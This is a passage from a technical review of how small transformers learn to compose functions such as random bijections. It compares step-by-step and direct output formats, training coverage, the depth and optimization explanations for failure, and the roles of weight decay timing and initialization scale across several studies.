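Each training list has only one identity, so two identities are never adjacent. In the step-by-step format, the model therefore never has to write the same string twice after reading it during training. Adjacent identities appear in fewer than half of the lists with five active functions, but in almost all lists with three.

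The errors and the shifts in slots and pairs all grow with distance from the trained number. This does not prove that the shifts cause the errors, because other things also change, including how often the model must copy. The gaps in the slots are also modest compared with the 5.3 of the strongest bias setting. The missing pair of identities may matter more, even though step-by-step models usually handle missing pairs of different bijections.

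Training on mixed lengths seems to avoid the problem. The model that Ramesh and colleagues trained on 100 random in-order compositions scored 100 percent for every number of active functions from zero to five. The failure to generalize across lengths therefore applies to training sets with a single length and is not a general limit of step-by-step models.

### Poor coverage or fewer compositions

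Strong bias also makes the sampler choose the same lists repeatedly, so lower accuracy could come from less variety instead of poor coverage. To separate the two, Pruthi and colleagues used the control models mentioned earlier, which they trained on equally few compositions drawn without bias. Suppose such a model scores 95 percent, while one trained on the biased set scores 60. Of the 40 points lost from a perfect score, 35 come from the bias and only 5 from having fewer compositions. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

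For bijections, poor coverage explained nearly all of the loss. For string operations, coverage had a substantial effect, but part of the loss came from the smaller number of compositions.

### Checking coverage before training

The simplest check is a table with one row for each function, including the identity, and one column for each slot. The experimenter counts how often each combination appears in training and how often it appears in the test. A similar table for neighbouring functions shows which pairs are missing. If $D_{\text{pos}}$ or $D_{\text{pair}}$ is infinite, the share of test lists that contain an unseen combination is more useful, and those lists need a separate score.

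With five options in each of five slots, 36 random training lists are enough to reduce the risk of missing any combination of option and slot to 1 percent. With 21 options per slot, it takes 190. Each combination will then probably appear at least once, but the results for 100 out-of-order lists suggest that one appearance is not enough.

An experimenter could instead arrange the lists so that every function appears equally often in every slot. With 21 options, 21 lists are enough if every slot goes through the options in the same order, shifted by one from the slot before. But each function would then always be followed by the same one, so training would show only 21 of the 441 possible pairs. Adding lists with other shifts fixes this. It also helps to count the lists by number of active functions and check that training includes runs of identities as long as those in the test.

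## Training without intermediate results: when models memorize compositions

Step-by-step models usually need only good coverage and a few dozen training compositions to generalize. Ramesh and colleagues trained direct-format models on up to 2,000 of the 3,125 in-order compositions of bijections, and the models still failed on the rest. In a random set of 2,000, each function appears in its slot in about 400 compositions. They used a 12-layer network mainly to give the direct-format models the best chance of succeeding, since one layer is enough in the step-by-step format.

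Training also failed to produce generalization when the compositions had only two functions. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues used 25 bijections in each of two slots, which makes 625 pairs, and trained on 500 of them. The average over all pairs implies that the model got about 40 percent of symbols right on the held-out pairs, so it learned something, but far from enough to generalize.

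A shortage of examples cannot explain these failures. About five strings are enough to reveal a composed table. The 2,000 compositions had about 50 strings each, and the 500 pairs had about 200 each.

### The 2026 retest

Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test with six bijections on the 26 letters and no identity. They trained a separate model for each composition length from two to six, using 80 percent of the possible lists. At every length, direct-format models scored 0 percent exact match on held-out compositions, averaged over five random seeds. The same models got 90 to 100 percent of new strings right when they had trained on the composition. A 12-layer network showed the same trend as the usual three-layer one.

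This confirms the failure that Ramesh and colleagues found. It also provides a separate score for held-out compositions, which the earlier averages did not.

Accuracy on held-out compositions did not rise late in training, either. Pruthi and colleagues tracked both exact match and average accuracy per letter, and they describe test accuracy as 0 percent throughout. The per-letter figure must be approximate, because guessing gets about 4 percent of letters right. Still, a score that low makes the partial learning seen with 500 pairs in the earlier study unlikely here.

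### Memorizing compositions and memorizing examples

These direct-format models do not memorize examples by storing particular inputs with their answers. There are about 166 million strings of six different letters, and 99.9 percent of the strings that Pruthi and colleagues generated were unique, so a model that had only stored its training strings would get almost every new string wrong.

The models must therefore have learned something that applies to any string. The simplest possibility is that they learned one composed table for each trained list, which would not help with any other list.

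In the retest, direct-format models trained on few strings per composition mostly memorized examples, while those trained on more strings memorized compositions.

An ordinary validation set would miss this failure. If an experimenter sets aside random sequences from the training data, nearly all of them pair new strings with compositions the model was trained on, so the model appears to generalize almost perfectly.

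Memorizing compositions is less compact than computing them from the individual functions. The table below compares the number of lookup-table entries a network needs to store each trained composition separately with the number it needs to compose the functions inside its layers. The last column counts a separate copy of each function for every slot in which it can appear.

| Training set | Entries to memorize compositions | Entries to compose functions |
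|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in-order lists of five functions | 20,000 | 200 |
| 500 of 625 pairs of bijections | 5,000 | 500 |
| 24 of 30 ordered pairs of six bijections | 624 | 312 |
| 576 of 720 orders of six bijections | 14,976 | 936 |

Memorizing the compositions takes two to 100 times as many entries, yet the models appear to memorize them in all four cases, though the 500 pairs are a partial exception. If training generally favors compact solutions, the effect is too weak here to prevent memorization.

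### A bijection with a permutation of positions

Ramesh and colleagues found one combination of function types that direct-format models do learn to compose. One slot held one of 25 bijections and the other held one of 25 permutations of the six positions, again giving 625 pairs. After training on 250 pairs, the model could handle all 625, whereas a model that only memorized those pairs would average about 46 percent accuracy across the full set.

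The two experiments with 625 pairs use the same format, network and number of functions, and differ only in the kind of function in one slot. Yet 250 pairs are enough in one experiment and 500 are too few in the other.

LSTMs did worse on the bijection–permutation task. After training on 250 pairs, four networks of different sizes scored between 22.5 and 69.1 percent. Ramesh and colleagues count these scores as failures. If they are averages over all 625 pairs, the best network got about half the symbols right on held-out pairs, so it did more than memorize.

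Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the transformer succeeds because the two functions act on separate features of the input. A bijection changes a symbol's value, and a permutation changes its position. They present this as speculation and do not test it on other functions that act on separate features.

Two other differences could also matter. One is that the functions give the same result in either order. For example, applying the toy function f to "0 1 3" gives "2 0 1", and the permutation that moves the last symbol to the front then gives "1 2 0". Applying the permutation first gives "3 0 1", which f also turns into "1 2 0".

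The other is that a transformer has separate parts for the two jobs, because attention moves information between positions and the MLP can replace one symbol with another. To write an output symbol, the network must find the input position it comes from, copy the symbol there, and look it up in the table. One layer could find the position, and the next could copy and replace the symbol. This would fit the finding that the model needs at least two to three layers for this task.

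An experiment could separate these explanations by giving each symbol a letter and a colour, with one function changing only the letter and the other only the colour. The functions would then act on separate features, but neither would need attention to move symbols between positions. If direct-format models failed on this task, separate features would not be enough for generalization. Pairs of permutations would also be useful to test, since both functions act on positions and their order usually matters.

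The retest did not include permutations of positions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this exception.

### The depth explanation

In the direct format, the network must finish the whole composition in a single pass through its layers, whose order is fixed.

Ramesh and colleagues point out that when functions can appear in either order, the network must apply g in a later layer than f to compute "f, then g", but f in a later layer than g to compute "g, then f". A single copy of each function is not enough for both orders, so the network may have to learn each function again in several layers. They therefore estimate that the direct format needs L times as many training compositions, where L is the number of functions in a list.

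They also prove that suitable weights exist. Their construction composes three functions in three layers and extends to L functions in L layers. Each position has a code with a separate part for each layer. In the first layer, the data token's code matches the first task token's, so attention copies the name of the first function to the data token. The MLP then looks up that function's output for the current symbol and replaces the symbol with it. The second layer does the same with the second task token, and so on. Each layer needs the lookup tables of all the functions, because any function may come in any position.

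Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that the direct format requires a number of layers proportional to L if the width grows at most polynomially with the number of functions. A single layer could instead store every composition, but its width would have to grow exponentially with L. With one hidden unit for each composition and symbol, storing the 3,125 in-order lists would take 31,250 hidden units, compared with 480 in the actual network.

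Later theory gives this conjecture only limited support. *Indexing* describes a 2025 proof that small transformers with masking, where each position can use only earlier positions (as in autoregressive models), need k layers for a version of the task that chains k functions. Without masking, a number of layers proportional to log k is enough. But the proof applies to networks with very few weights relative to the size of the functions, and tables of ten entries are too small to meet that condition.

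For small tables, a network could in principle use fewer layers by combining functions before applying them to the data. One layer would merge the first two functions into a single table and, at the same time, the next two into another. The next layer would merge those two tables. Eight functions would need three layers of merging and a fourth to apply the final table, instead of eight layers. Merging two tables of ten entries takes about 1,000 hidden units, however many functions are available. Masking doesn't prevent this, because each position needs only functions that come earlier in the list. The conjecture therefore seems too strong if the number of symbols stays fixed.

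Too little depth also does not explain the failures well. The network of Ramesh and colleagues has 12 layers and needs to compose at most five functions. The three-layer network of Pruthi and colleagues may be too shallow for six functions, but it also fails on two, for which it has enough layers.

The need for several copies also cannot explain the 2023 failures, because each function there has its own slot and needs only one copy. The argument fits the retest better, since Pruthi and colleagues allow the functions in any order. The bijection–permutation task also requires two functions in one pass, yet the model learns it.

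### The training pairs contain enough information

Another possibility is that the training data do not determine the answers for held-out compositions. With bijections, they usually do. Write g∘f for "f, then g", and let f′ and g′ be two other functions from the same slots. Then

$$g\circ f=(g\circ f')\circ(g'\circ f')^{-1}\circ(g'\circ f).$$

The three composed tables on the right determine the one on the left, because the inverse cancels f′ and g′. With 500 of the 625 pairs in training, there are about 295 such ways to work out an average held-out pair, and 49 well-chosen pairs are enough to determine all 625. The same method works for five functions if we split each list into a first and a second part. So a learner could answer the held-out prompts from the training data without seeing any function on its own.

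In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (previously titled *The Coverage Principle*), Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) study when transformers use such relations. Their basic task has three input tokens. A random function combines the first two into an intermediate value, and a second random function combines that value with the third token. Training examples include the final answer but not the intermediate value.

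A pair of bijections has the same structure. The first task token and the data symbol determine an intermediate symbol, and the second task token determines which function is applied to it. Suppose f turns 0 into 2 and another function h turns 3 into 2. Then "f on 0" and "h on 3" are interchangeable, because they lead to the same answer whatever function comes next. A model can learn this from training examples in which the two give matching answers for several different second functions.

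Chang and colleagues count how many training contexts show that two fragments are interchangeable. Models learned to answer test examples correctly earlier in training when there was more such evidence, and a single context was not enough in practice. In the experiment with 50 tokens, an eight-layer GPT-2 model trained from random weights failed on new combinations when trained on little data. With about 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples, accuracy rose sharply to near 100 percent. Transformers can therefore learn to compose two functions in a single pass without intermediate results in the training data.

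This makes the failure on pairs of bijections harder to explain. In the task of Chang and colleagues, two interchangeable fragments share about four contexts on average at 20,000 examples. (The context counts in this paragraph are calculated from the sizes of the data sets.) With pairs of bijections, they also share about four at 250 training pairs, and about 15 at 500. By this measure, 500 pairs provide more than enough evidence, but the model got only about 40 percent of held-out symbols right. In the retest, the 24 training pairs provide only about two shared contexts, so too little evidence may partly explain the score of zero.

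Ramesh and colleagues use the stricter test, however. They withhold whole pairs, so the two task tokens in a test prompt have never appeared together in training. Chang and colleagues withhold only individual examples, much as Liška and colleagues withheld some inputs from every pair of tables. With 20,000 training examples, any given first and third token still appear together in about eight of them. Chang and colleagues also use a much larger network, though enlarging it from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights did not change how the amount of data needed grew with the number of tokens.

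In the same study, intermediate results also helped on a task other than bijections. For a chain of three steps, the data needed grew as the number of tokens to the power of 2.58 in the direct format and 1.76 with written-out steps. Doubling the number of tokens thus required about six times as much data in the direct format and 3.4 times as much with the steps.

Chang and colleagues also identify a structure for which direct training works poorly. If the second token affects both the first and second steps, fragments with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only when their second tokens also match. The model failed to generalize fully even when trained on most of the possible examples, and writing out the steps only partly helped. Chains of bijections do not have this problem, because each task token affects only one step.

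### Why training may not find the solution

Even where suitable weights exist, training may not reach them. Gradient descent can end at weights that memorize the trained compositions, where the loss is too low to drive much further change. Ramesh and colleagues explain the direct-format failures this way.

They compare the problem to finding the smallest set of functions that generates a whole group, which they say takes time proportional to the group's size. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, because the task tokens identify the functions in each composition, and a missing table can be recovered from the equation for four pairs in a few operations. The difficulty seems to come from learning by gradient descent rather than from the puzzle itself.

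In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) explain one way that learning compositions without intermediate results can fail. They note that transformers can easily express long compositions but have repeatedly had trouble learning them. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of steps. If every chain except the right one gives an equally high loss, the gradient does not indicate where to search. Intermediate results help because they let the model learn each step separately.

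The number of steps alone cannot explain the results on bijections, since models already fail with two steps. A more likely reason is that learning only one of the two bijections brings no gain. A model that has learned f perfectly but has learned nothing about g can work out the intermediate symbol, but it still has only a 10 percent chance of guessing the final one. A composed table also does not reveal what f is, because for any table the model uses for f, some table for g gives the right result. Only a comparison of several compositions can show which tables fit all of them.

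When a composition combines a bijection and a permutation, learning only one of them already improves accuracy. A model that knows the bijection's table but not the permutation can apply the table to all six input symbols and guess which result belongs in each position. It would get about 25 percent of symbols right, compared with 10 percent for blind guessing. Examples of a single composition are also enough to identify both functions. A string of six identical symbols shows one entry of the table regardless of the permutation. Once the table is known, a string of six different symbols shows where the permutation moves each one.

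This explanation fits both experiments with 625 pairs, whereas depth alone does not. It remains a hypothesis, because neither study measured how the loss changes when a model has learned only one of the two functions. An experimenter could test it by fixing the correct table for f in an early layer and training the rest of the network. If the model then generalized to held-out pairs, the difficulty would be learning both functions at once.

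There are reasons to be cautious about general claims that compositions are hard to learn. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that most hardness proofs show only that some function in a large class is hard, not that a particular one is. More recent proofs cover one fixed function, full parity, which computes whether a string has an odd number of ones. No such proof is known for the task Noroozizadeh and colleagues study, and learning random bijections is a different problem from both.

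Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found a long composition that transformers learn without intermediate results. The model memorizes the connections in a network where many separate paths start from the same root node. Given the last node of a path, it must output the first node after the root. Following the connections backwards would take up to ten steps. The model was trained on the connections and on the answers for 75 percent of the paths, and it reached up to 100 percent accuracy on the other paths, in networks of as many as 50,000 nodes.

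The model manages this because nodes on the same path end up with similar vectors, so it can find the answer by similarity in a single step. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the token vectors at their random starting values, the model failed. Random bijections offer no comparable shortcut, because applying a random table preserves no property of a symbol, whereas a step along a path leads to another node on the same path. The model's success shows that a task described as a long composition may have an easier solution, in which case the number of steps is a poor guide to its difficulty.

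### Equivalent compositions as an explanation

Pruthi and colleagues argue that direct-format models succeed mainly when training includes an equivalent composition. This explanation fits the gains from shared equivalents and predicts the zero accuracy on random bijections.

It does not fit the bijection–permutation task, where no two of the 625 pairs compute the same function. Pairs with different tables give different results on some string of identical symbols. Pairs with the same table but different permutations give different results on any string of six different symbols. Partial agreement cannot account for the success either, because two pairs with the same table agree on at most 10 percent of strings, and two with different random tables almost never agree. So direct-format models can generalize to new functions, at least of this kind.

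The explanation also does not show why models memorize compositions, only what they can and cannot answer once they do. Step-by-step models learn to compose the bijections even though they train on the same lists, also without equivalents.

Of the three explanations, optimization fits the evidence best. Depth explains why composing in a single pass can require more copies of each function, and equivalents explain many apparent successes. But only a difficulty in training can explain why one set of 625 pairs works and the other does not, even though in both cases the network has enough layers and the data determine the answers. Some later direct-format models generalize on other composition tasks after a change in their starting weights or weight decay, which also suggests that the difficulty lies in training. Stronger weight decay alone is apparently not enough for bijections. Pruthi and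 colleagues' models still scored zero with a weight decay of 0.1, a hundred times the value Ramesh and colleagues used.

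## Initialization and weight decay: direct-format models that do generalize

Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Pruthi and colleagues could get direct-format models to compose random bijections, but two other studies found settings in which small transformers compose two functions in a single pass. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used four additive functions, and *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) used random bijections. (This is a different Zhang from the one whose group trained models on sine and cosine functions.) Both studies varied the size of the initial weights and the strength of weight decay.

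### The two settings

Before training, the program fills each weight matrix with random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution centered at zero. The initialization scale sets how large these numbers are. If a matrix has d inputs, a standard deviation of about 1/√d keeps the vectors at roughly the same length from layer to layer.

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every update. With learning rate η, decay strength λ and an update u computed from the gradient, the new weights are

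$$W - \eta\,u - \eta\lambda W.$$

Weight decay shrinks all the weights towards zero, while the gradient restores those that help reduce the loss. Storing a separate table for each trained pair of functions takes more weights than storing each function once, so weight decay might lead the model to learn composition. Small initial weights might have the same effect, because the network then starts close to a very simple function.

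The two papers use the symbol γ in opposite senses. Zhang and colleagues set the standard deviation of the initial weights to $d^{-\gamma}$, so a larger γ means smaller weights, whereas Ali sets it to $\gamma/\sqrt d$, so a larger γ means larger weights. To put both on one scale, let s be the standard deviation times √d, which is Ali's γ. The ordinary choice is s = 1, or γ = 0.5 for Zhang and colleagues. In a matrix with 64 inputs, their γ = 0.2 corresponds to s = 3.5, and their γ = 0.8 to s = 0.29.

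### Four additive functions

Zhang and colleagues used the functions x + 5, x + 1, x − 2 and x − 8. Each nine-token input contains a number, two task tokens directly after it, and other numbers that don't affect the answer. For example, 23 followed by the task tokens for + 5 and + 1 gives 29. They trained on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of functions and held out "− 2, then − 8" and the reverse order.

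Both held-out pairs subtract 10 in total. The trained pairs change the number by −16, −7, −4, −3, −1, 2, 3, 6 or 10, so none is equivalent to a held-out pair or gives the same output as one on any number. The test is still narrow, because the two held-out pairs are the same function, so it covers only one new function.

The main model was a GPT-2 with 10 layers, trained on 900,000 sequences. At a fixed weight decay of 0.01, Zhang and colleagues found three phases as they made the initial weights smaller:

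| Initial weights | New inputs for trained pairs | Held-out pairs | What the model has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | poor | poor | individual examples |
| Medium | good | poor | each pair as a whole |
| Small | good | good | the separate functions |

Stronger weight decay pushed models in the same direction as smaller initial weights. Each setting in this comparison is an average of three runs.

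In the middle phase, models memorize compositions, as direct-format models of random bijections do. Models with larger initial weights gave unrelated answers for the two held-out orders. Those with smaller initial weights usually gave the same wrong answer for both, having learned that order does not matter but not what each function does.

To test whether the composing models calculate an intermediate result, Zhang and colleagues blocked the information from the second task token in a two-layer model. They then compared the output vectors for inputs that should have the same intermediate result, such as 23 + 5 and 30 − 2. The vectors were similar in the model that generalized and mostly dissimilar in one that had memorized pairs. This is good evidence that the two models work differently, since a model can memorize whole pairs without representing 28 as a separate step.

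They also measured the complexity of the weights by their stable rank. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches different directions, and its stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. The stable rank is close to 1 if one direction dominates and equals the matrix's size if the matrix stretches all directions equally. In the first layer's query matrix, which helps determine which tokens the model attends to, the stable rank fell from phase to phase. The matrix's rows also clustered in a few directions, an effect called condensation, so the network behaved like a smaller one.

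These measurements fit the idea that simpler weights favour composition, but do not prove it, because the same settings could cause both. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea further by altering some pairs so that they no longer followed from their two functions. They predicted that only models with small initial weights would take longer to learn the data, and this is what happened. When they altered the two orders of "+ 5" and "+ 1", the pairs built from these two functions were also noticeably slower to learn than the rest. A model that stored every pair separately would not be expected to slow down on "+ 5, then + 5", which was not altered.

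However, addition may make composition much easier. In the composing model, the vectors for the numbers formed a regular pattern with steps of 3 and 4, which combine to give the differences between the four functions. Random lookup tables have no such pattern. A model that has learned to move along a number line could also reach −10 by interpolating between −7 and −16.

### Random bijections of 16 symbols

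Ali replaced the number line with eight random bijections on 16 symbols and trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of bijections. The input is one data symbol followed by two task tokens, and the model must output the final symbol directly. Each training pair appears with all 16 symbols, which gives 720 training examples. The other 19 pairs give 304 test examples.

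Equivalent pairs cannot explain the models' success here. There are about 21 trillion bijections on 16 symbols, so two of the 64 pairs are very unlikely to share a table by accident. Even the closest of the 45 trained tables typically agrees with a held-out table on only three or four of its 16 entries, so reusing a trained table would give at most about 25 percent accuracy.

Ali trained models at six initialization scales and six strengths of weight decay, with three runs for each combination. Without weight decay, accuracy on held-out pairs was between 0.13 and 0.17 at every initialization scale. Uniform guessing would give only 0.06, so these models had apparently generalized slightly, though Ali calls their accuracy chance level. The best average accuracy was 0.90, at an initialization scale of s = 0.8 and a weight decay of 0.001.

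A separate set of 40 runs at s = 0.8 shows how narrow the useful range is. It has eight runs for each decay strength, which makes it more reliable than most of the paper's experiments:

| Weight decay | Held-out accuracy | Participation ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 42.4 |
| 0.0003 | 0.68 | 38.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.93 | 32.5 |
| 0.003 | 0.28 | 25.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 21.6 |

The participation ratio is another measure of how many directions a matrix uses. It is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, and here it can range from 1 to 64. Ali computed it a fifth of the way through training for the matrices that carry the information attention moves. The models that composed had intermediate values, so using fewer directions was not always better. With too much weight decay, a model may fail because it can no longer fit the data.

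The two studies also got different results for initialization, but they tested different ranges of initial weights and used different tasks, models and training lengths. Ali got his best results with s between 0.8 and 1.1, close to the ordinary choice, and worse results with smaller weights, though his repeated tests of small weights went no lower than s = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues needed weights well below the ordinary size. Their example of a composing model has γ = 0.8, which is s = 0.29 for 64 inputs and less for wider matrices. Ali's results still show that small initial weights are not necessary for composing random bijections.

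### When weight decay matters

Ali's main claim is about the timing of weight decay. He trained models at s = 0.8 for 20,000 updates and applied a decay of 0.004 during only 5,000 of them, which gives the same total decay as applying 0.001 throughout.

| Updates with weight decay | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
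| all, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 |

(The paper's introduction also lists the last 5,000 updates as a failure, but the detailed results give 0.735.) Applying the same total decay over 2,000 updates gave a similar pattern, with 0.10 for an early window, 0.85 for a middle one and 0.50 for a late one. The total amount of decay is therefore not enough to predict the result.

Ali then moved the start of the 5,000-update window in small steps. Starting at update 0 gave 0.15, at 100 gave 0.61 with large differences between runs, and at 400 gave 0.93. He concludes that weight decay at the very beginning has no effect, because neither the memorized tables nor the shared functions have formed yet and decay shrinks both equally.

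That explanation does not quite fit. A window from 0 to 5,000 and one from 400 to 5,400 have 4,600 updates in common, yet the first fails and the second succeeds. If decay in the first 400 updates did nothing, the first window should have helped almost as much as the second. It seems more likely that strong decay at the very start does harm. This would also fit the phase diagram, where a constant decay of 0.003 or more leads to failure at s = 0.7 and above. To check, one could apply decay in the first 400 updates and again from 5,000 to 10,000. Accuracy well below 0.93 would indicate that early decay is harmful.

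Ali's mathematical model has a more basic problem. It splits the output for data symbol k and functions i and j into a memorizing part and a shared part:

$$M_{ij}\,e_k + \left(u_j^{\top} W_2\, u_i\right) W_1 e_k.$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector for the symbol, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the vectors for the two functions, and $M_{ij}$ is a separate matrix for each pair. In this model the memorizing part grows at a rate that does not depend on s, while the shared part grows in proportion to s². Ali uses this difference to derive both the critical window and the greater risk of failure with small initial weights.

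However, the expression in brackets is a single number, so for a given symbol the shared part can only lengthen, shorten or reverse one fixed vector, whatever the pair of functions. It cannot represent 64 different compositions, or even the eight base functions. This model therefore does not capture the choice between memorizing and composing, and it leaves open what causes the timing effect in real transformers.

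### Seeds, depth and optimizer

Most of Ali's results are averages over three runs, each with its own random starting weights (its seed). For four initialization scales he did 12 runs each, with weight decay in a well-placed window. At s = 1.1 all 12 models scored at least 0.84 on held-out pairs, and the average was 0.97. At s = 0.5 the average was 0.64, but few models scored near it. Eight scored above 0.5, some as high as 0.99, and the other four scored between 0.18 and 0.27.

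He also tried a four-layer network and replaced AdamW with ordinary gradient descent with momentum (SGD):

| Weight decay | 2 layers, AdamW | 2 layers, SGD | 4 layers, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of training | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Middle of training | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Constant | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The timing effect thus does not depend on AdamW. But constant decay, the usual practice, is much less dependable than the best setting of the phase diagram suggests. With two layers and AdamW, it scored 0.91 in one experiment and 0.77 in another with the same stated settings, so three runs are too few to measure its effect reliably. With four layers, it hardly helped. Even with decay in the middle of training, two of the nine four-layer runs stayed below 0.20.

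### Where timing made no difference

Ali reports that the timing effect did not appear on two other tasks. One was addition modulo 67, a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Constant weight decay led to generalization after about 700 updates, compared with about 3,500 when decay was on only from 10 to 60 percent of training.

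The other was SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "jump" only on its own, and the test used it in longer commands. No schedule produced a single fully correct sequence. Zhang and colleagues improved results on SCAN with small initial weights and strong weight decay, but they held out combinations with "turn left" and used a GPT-2 architecture. Ali concludes that timing can matter only where the model can reach both a memorizing and a composing solution.

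His paper is a single-author preprint, which is a reason for caution about its exact numbers. But the gap between accuracies near 0.15 and near 0.9 recurs in several of its experiments and is far too large to be noise in the test items.

### Comparison with the runs that failed

Ali's task is the closest successful match to the failed experiments on pairs of bijections, but the set-ups differ in many ways at once:

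| | Ali | Ramesh and colleagues | Pruthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 8, in either slot | 25 for each slot | 6, in either slot |
| Symbols | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| String length | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Trained pairs | 45 of 64 | 500 of 625 | 24 of 30 |
| Training sequences | 720 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Updates | 15,000 to 20,000 | about 19,500 | about 20,000 or more |
| Layers and width | 2 and 64 | 12 and 120 | 3 and 120 |
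| Peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 (best constant value) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Held-out accuracy | about 0.9 | about 0.4 per symbol (implied) | 0 (exact match) |

Scoring explains part of the gap, but exact match alone would not lower Ali's 90 percent to zero. If errors were independent, exact match on strings of length six would lower it to about 53 percent.

More practice does not explain why Ali's model succeeded either. It was trained on each entry of a trained pair's table about 2,700 times in 15,000 updates, compared with about 12,000 times for Ramesh and colleagues' model and over 90,000 for Pruthi and colleagues'.

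The number of functions may explain some of the difference from the 2026 retest. In Ali's training data, two interchangeable inputs share about four contexts, compared with about two in the retest. But such inputs share about 15 contexts in the data of Ramesh and colleagues, whose model does worse than Ali's, so other factors must also matter.

Depth is another possible explanation, though the problem would be too many layers rather than too few. Ramesh and colleagues used 12 layers with constant decay, and Ali's models almost always failed with constant decay at only four layers. The three-layer network in the retest falls between Ali's two cases.

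Neither study of the failures reports its initialization scale. Both use versions of nanoGPT, whose standard code draws most weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. If they kept this value, s is about 0.22 at their width of 120. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that such small weights favour composition, but Ali's suggest that they make it less likely, since a third of his runs failed even at the larger scale of s = 0.5.

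The studies also differ in prompt order. In both successful studies the data symbol comes before the task tokens, and in both sets of failures it comes after them. When the data symbol comes first, the model can compute the intermediate symbol at the first task token, where it cannot yet attend to the second. Whatever it computes there must be independent of the second function, as composition requires. When the task tokens come first, the model can attend to both at every data position, and may more easily learn a lookup table for that pair. Nobody has tested the effect of prompt order in isolation. It cannot always be decisive, because Ramesh and colleagues put the task tokens first and still succeeded with a bijection and a permutation.

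### How much weight decay each study applied

The learning rates differ as much as the decay strengths, so λ alone does not show how far decay shrinks the weights over a whole run. A rough measure of total shrinkage is the average learning rate times the decay strength times the number of updates:

| Run | Total shrinkage | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | 0.004 | mostly wrong |
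| Ali, decay 0.0003 | 0.014 | partly right |
| Ali, decay 0.001 | 0.045 | mostly right |
| Ali, decay 0.003 | 0.135 | mostly wrong |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 0.3 | wrong |

By this measure, the two failed studies would have fallen outside the range in which Ali's models compose, with Ramesh and colleagues using too little weight decay and Pruthi and colleagues too much. That would explain why the hundredfold higher decay in the latter study did not help.

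This calculation suggests an experiment but does not explain the gap. The right amount of decay probably depends on the network, the data and the optimizer, and Ali's timing results show that the same total decay can have very different effects depending on when it is applied. Ramesh and colleagues already used Ali's best value of λ itself.

Ali's decay may also have been stronger than his published update rule implies. Under that rule, a decay of 0.001 shrinks the weights by only about 1 percent in the first fifth of training, yet by then the participation ratio was 32.5 instead of 42.4, a large change for so little shrinkage. If his program applied the decay without multiplying it by the learning rate, the total shrinkage at his best setting would be about 15 instead of 0.045. Both failed studies would then have used far too little decay, rather than one using too little and the other too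 much. The paper's accompanying code should settle this.

A useful experiment would reuse the retest's pairs of bijections and vary λ from 0.0001 to well above 0.1, at several initialization scales and with at least a dozen seeds per setting. It would also record accuracy on the trained pairs, to distinguish models that memorize from models that weight decay has kept from learning anything. If every setting failed, the next step would be to take Ali's working model and change one feature at a time, starting with the prompt order, then the string length, then the number of layers.

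## Checking inside the model whether it composes

Accuracy on held-out compositions measures how often a model is right, but not how it arrives at its answers. To find that out, researchers need a hypothesis about the procedure and evidence from the trained network. Ramesh and colleagues based their hypothesis on the one-layer transformer they had constructed by hand, then looked for signs of the same procedure in models trained in the step-by-step format.

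### The constructed transformer on a single symbol

The construction applies three functions to one symbol. With the toy functions from the start, the correct results for the list "f id g" and the symbol 0 are 2, 2 and 3.

Each token's vector has separate parts for data symbols, task tokens and position. Every symbol and every function has a coordinate of its own, so the parts never interfere. The position codes repeat after three places, which gives the symbol 0, in fourth place, the same code as the first task token. (The proof mentions a gap of four at one point, but its matrices use three.) The network then writes the first result as follows:

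1. Attention compares only the position codes. It finds the task token with the matching code, f, and adds it to the vector for 0.
2. The MLP has one hidden unit for each pair of function and symbol. The symbol 0 raises all the units for 0 by one, and f lowers all the units for other functions by one. Only the unit for "f on 0" ends up above zero, and the nonlinear function sets any negative values to zero.
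3. This unit adds the vector for 2 and subtracts those for 0 and f. Only 2 remains, so the network predicts 2 as the next token.

In symbols, with $x$ for the data symbol's vector and $x_F$ for the task token's,

$$\underbrace{x + x_F}_{\text{after attention}} + \underbrace{F(x) - x - x_F}_{\text{from the MLP}} = F(x).$$

The program appends the 2 to the sequence. Its position code matches the second task token, and the process starts again.

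| Pass | Current symbol | Task token fetched | Active hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | f | f on 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | id | id on 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | g | g on 2 | 3 |

The same weights work for every list, because each pass uses only one task token and one symbol.

The MLP is necessary because attention only adds the two vectors. Suppose the network scored each possible output by adding one number for the symbol and another for the function. Since f sends 0 to 2 and g sends 0 to 1, the function's number for output 2 minus its number for output 1 would have to be larger for f than for g. But f sends 3 to 1 and g sends 3 to 2, which requires that difference to be smaller for f. No numbers meet both requirements, so the network needs units that respond to pairs of symbol and function.

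### Why trained networks need more hidden units

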